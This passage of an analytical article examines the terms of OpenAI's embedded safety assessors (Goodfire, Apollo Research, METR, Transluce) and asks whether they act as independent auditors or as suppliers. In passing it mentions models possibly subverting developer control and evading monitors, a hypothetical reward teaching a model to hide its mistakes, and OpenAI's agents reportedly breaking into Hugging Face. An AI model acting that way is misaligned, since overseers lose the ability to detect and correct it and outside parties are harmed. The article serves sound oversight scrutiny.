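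The two companies did not agree on a sale, partly because Goodfire's managers saw more value in having several developers as customers. OpenAI's competitors would be less willing to let Goodfire examine their models if OpenAI owned it. This commercial reason for independence differs from an auditor's, though the two overlap.

One of those competitors, Anthropic, already owns a small part of Goodfire. Its reported $1 million investment in 2025 bought about half a per cent of the company at Goodfire's valuation at the time. A sale at $5 billion would have brought Anthropic roughly $25 million at most, too little to matter to a company of its size. The more plausible worry is that Anthropic could learn how OpenAI trains its models, because Goodfire's researchers will see this and Goodfire's adviser Olah co-founded Anthropic. Cammarata and some of his colleagues also used to work at OpenAI, so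 they may be judging the work of people they once worked with.

None of this is evidence that anyone has passed on a secret or softened a finding. OpenAI's protocols for the programme include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. If Goodfire published its own disclosures, readers could judge these connections.

### Four assessors on different terms

| Assessor | Scope | Length | Access | Main readers | Publication |
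|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Monitoring training runs and debugging models | Not reported | Internal models and training signals | OpenAI's researchers | Findings as the work proceeds |
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Four months | Agreed models, training records and staff | OpenAI and the public | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not reported | Checkpoints, training attempts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI and the public | Findings, with redactions |
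| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | A few models, including at least one internal one, and selected tests | The public and a board committee | One report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four, because Goodfire promised "deep access" without explaining what that meant. The magazine also objects that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor. Some variation makes sense, since an assessor who uses written tests doesn't need the same material as one who reads activations. But different terms make the results harder to compare, and an assessor who negotiates alone has less power to insist on a term.

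Apollo's agreement is more specific. It will send six people to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can examine relevant code and data, see the model's reasoning and rewards during reinforcement learning, and query intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, or for security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable.

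Under the terms Zvi quotes, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer says that a monitor was off for a week, for example, Apollo needs either OpenAI's confirmation or the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to describe such limits as essential. The right helps readers tell a clean result from an unfinished investigation, though it helps less if Apollo never learns which engineer to ask.

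METR has a smaller scope, a single reinforcement learning run, but more freedom to choose its own priorities and experiments within it. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". When OpenAI made the announcement, the two organisations had also provisionally agreed on a second study, of OpenAI's monitors, but had not settled its scope.

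Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most complete account of any assessor's terms. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on their requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although outsiders have no other way to learn about those models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will still receive the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take complaints directly to it.

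Assessors need time as well as access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers, two of them from METR, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they acknowledged in their report that the agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Apollo has much longer, at four months, but it also has four broad claims to check.

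OpenAI can also influence when findings appear. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Computer-security researchers similarly delay publication so that attackers can't exploit a flaw before it is fixed. This reasoning is persuasive for a weakness in a public model's safeguards, but less so for a fault in an internal model that outsiders can't reach, unless a released model might have the same fault.

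### The argument over employee-like access

On 12 September, Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, argues that the programme doesn't provide it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, she says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

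OpenAI replied that the field has no standard for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It didn't have to give anyone in this programme so much access to training data, and these terms are stronger than it has usually offered. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, from November 2025, describes outside teams applying their own methods to early versions of models. Those teams could learn how a model behaved, and an assessor with training records can also investigate why it behaved that way.

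The disagreement became public within three weeks. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said that the assessors had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

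Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused. Both accounts could be accurate if Chen was describing the first of Apollo's two stages and Meinke expected that stage to cover more. But records from one training run can't show whether models misbehaved during internal use, which is one of Apollo's four claims. Unless OpenAI widens access later, Apollo will have to leave that claim unresolved. Researchers at Nightingale expect Apollo to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

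The dispute at least shows that an assessor can complain publicly about its host in the middle of a project. Apollo also has business interests, including a monitoring product called Watcher that it promotes on its website, so such interests don't necessarily keep an assessor quiet. Goodfire, METR and Transluce either declined to comment to TechCrunch or didn't reply.

### METR's access to Anthropic

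Altman made his promise in response to a similar one from Anthropic. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff employee-like access, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic too treats assessors differently from one another, giving its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

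METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, from the following month, gives some idea of the effects of redaction. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. METR published these conclusions, which were awkward for Anthropic. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could have helped other developers move faster.

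Readers therefore got METR's judgement without most of what they needed to check it. If they trust METR, that is still better than a company's description of itself. But OpenAI could match Anthropic's offer in full without solving the problem of secret evidence.

METR had worked with several developers on more restrictive terms earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies shared their most capable internal models, and METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could include in the public report. Under this kind of approval rule, information stays secret until the company agrees to release it, whereas a redaction rule lets the assessor publish anything the company doesn't choose to remove.

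### A supplier's contract and an auditor's

Zvi thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, but he is glad OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in October, said of the whole programme that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if auditors had real employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job".

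Access alone doesn't show whether Goodfire is acting as a supplier or an auditor, because a supplier may also have excellent access. Suppose Goodfire finds that a reward in one training run taught a model to hide its mistakes, and tells OpenAI's researchers, who remove the reward and retrain the model. That would complete a supplier's job, but an auditor would still have to tell someone outside the research team what the model had learned and whether OpenAI's own monitors had detected it.

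The most important term is therefore who is entitled to the findings. Goodfire is a supplier if OpenAI can keep them to itself, but is doing an auditor's job if it must also report them to the public or to someone who can overrule the research team. A right to publish is weaker than a duty to report, because a company can choose not to use a right. Goodfire has announced that it will publish, but its known terms don't include a duty to report bad news to anyone except its client. Transluce's promise to give the board committee its full findings is much closer to an auditor's term, and OpenAI could add the same term to Goodfire's agreement without making any secrets public.

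OpenAI has good reasons to prefer a supplier. In the week of the announcement, California's attorney general sued the company and, according to ITPro, alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A public report of another such incident could become evidence in court. This is also why the public has an interest in Goodfire being obliged to report its findings to someone other than OpenAI.

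The choice of questions matters too. METR can look for failures that OpenAI hasn't thought of, at least within its assigned run. Goodfire may also find such failures, since its monitoring is meant to catch what other methods miss. But if OpenAI decides which runs Goodfire examines and when a fault counts as fixed, Goodfire may never examine the most worrying run, however good its work is. Zvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job.

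Payment is a less reliable guide to independence, because companies also pay the accountants who audit them. According to the marketing firm Stan Ventures, OpenAI's earlier policy gave outside testers money or subsidised computing, and payment never depended on whether the results were favourable. Such a policy protects the current report but can't guarantee the tester another contract. Even Transluce, which accepts no fee, wants OpenAI to let it conduct a broader assessment in early 2027. All four assessors need OpenAI's goodwill to some extent. Goodfire's additional problem is that other AI developers are potential customers who may notice how discreet it is.

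Goodfire would also face a conflict of interest if it both worked on a model and audited it. In the United States, an accounting firm generally can't keep the books of a public company it audits, because it would be checking its own work. Goodfire would have a similar problem if it helped fix a model's tendency to deceive and then certified that the model was honest. The conflict would be worse if OpenAI had also trained the model on one of Goodfire's probes. Goodfire's announced aim of improving alignment is broad enough to allow this, although neither company has said it plans to do so. McGrath's proposal to reserve some tools for testing would help, but a separate organisation should do the testing.

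The case for the arrangement is strong if Goodfire is treated as a supplier rather than an auditor. Outsiders can't monitor a training run in progress, when OpenAI's researchers can still stop it, change its data or remove a faulty reward. Employees may also speak more freely to someone helping them fix a fault than to someone writing a report about it. Preventing even one serious failure this way would matter more than whether Goodfire's contract met an auditor's standard. But OpenAI shouldn't then cite Goodfire's presence as evidence that an independent body has found its models safe.

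### Evidence that outsiders can't check

The arrangement changes what academics can contribute. With open weights, they can test a probe or look for a circuit in a finished model. To repeat Goodfire's work at OpenAI, they would also need the checkpoints, the training data and the rewards. Companies seldom publish all of these, even for open-weight models. To find out how a leading model learned to deceive its users, a doctoral student may have to join OpenAI or one of its contractors.

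Goodfire's work with Ai2 suggests a partial solution. Ai2's training materials are public, so another group can remove the examples Goodfire identified and retrain the model to check whether they were the right ones. Goodfire could test each new method on Ai2's models first, publish the result, and only then use it at OpenAI. Outsiders would then know how often the method worked in at least one setting they could inspect, but not whether it worked as well on OpenAI's models. Some of the behaviour that worries OpenAI may also not appear in Ai2's smaller models.

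The embedded assessors could also check one another. METR already has access to checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. If Goodfire studies the same run, METR could repeat Goodfire's main experiment and publish whether it got the same result, even if OpenAI redacted the details. OpenAI would need to let the two groups share their methods, but it wouldn't have to give anyone new access to the model.

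A contractor with several clients may eventually learn things that no single developer can. If Goodfire found the same fault in training runs at three companies, it would have good evidence that the fault was general and not a quirk of one company's data. Academics would want that comparison more than another study of a single model. Each client's confidentiality terms could prevent Goodfire from publishing the comparison, unless the clients agreed in advance to let it report shared problems without naming the companies involved.
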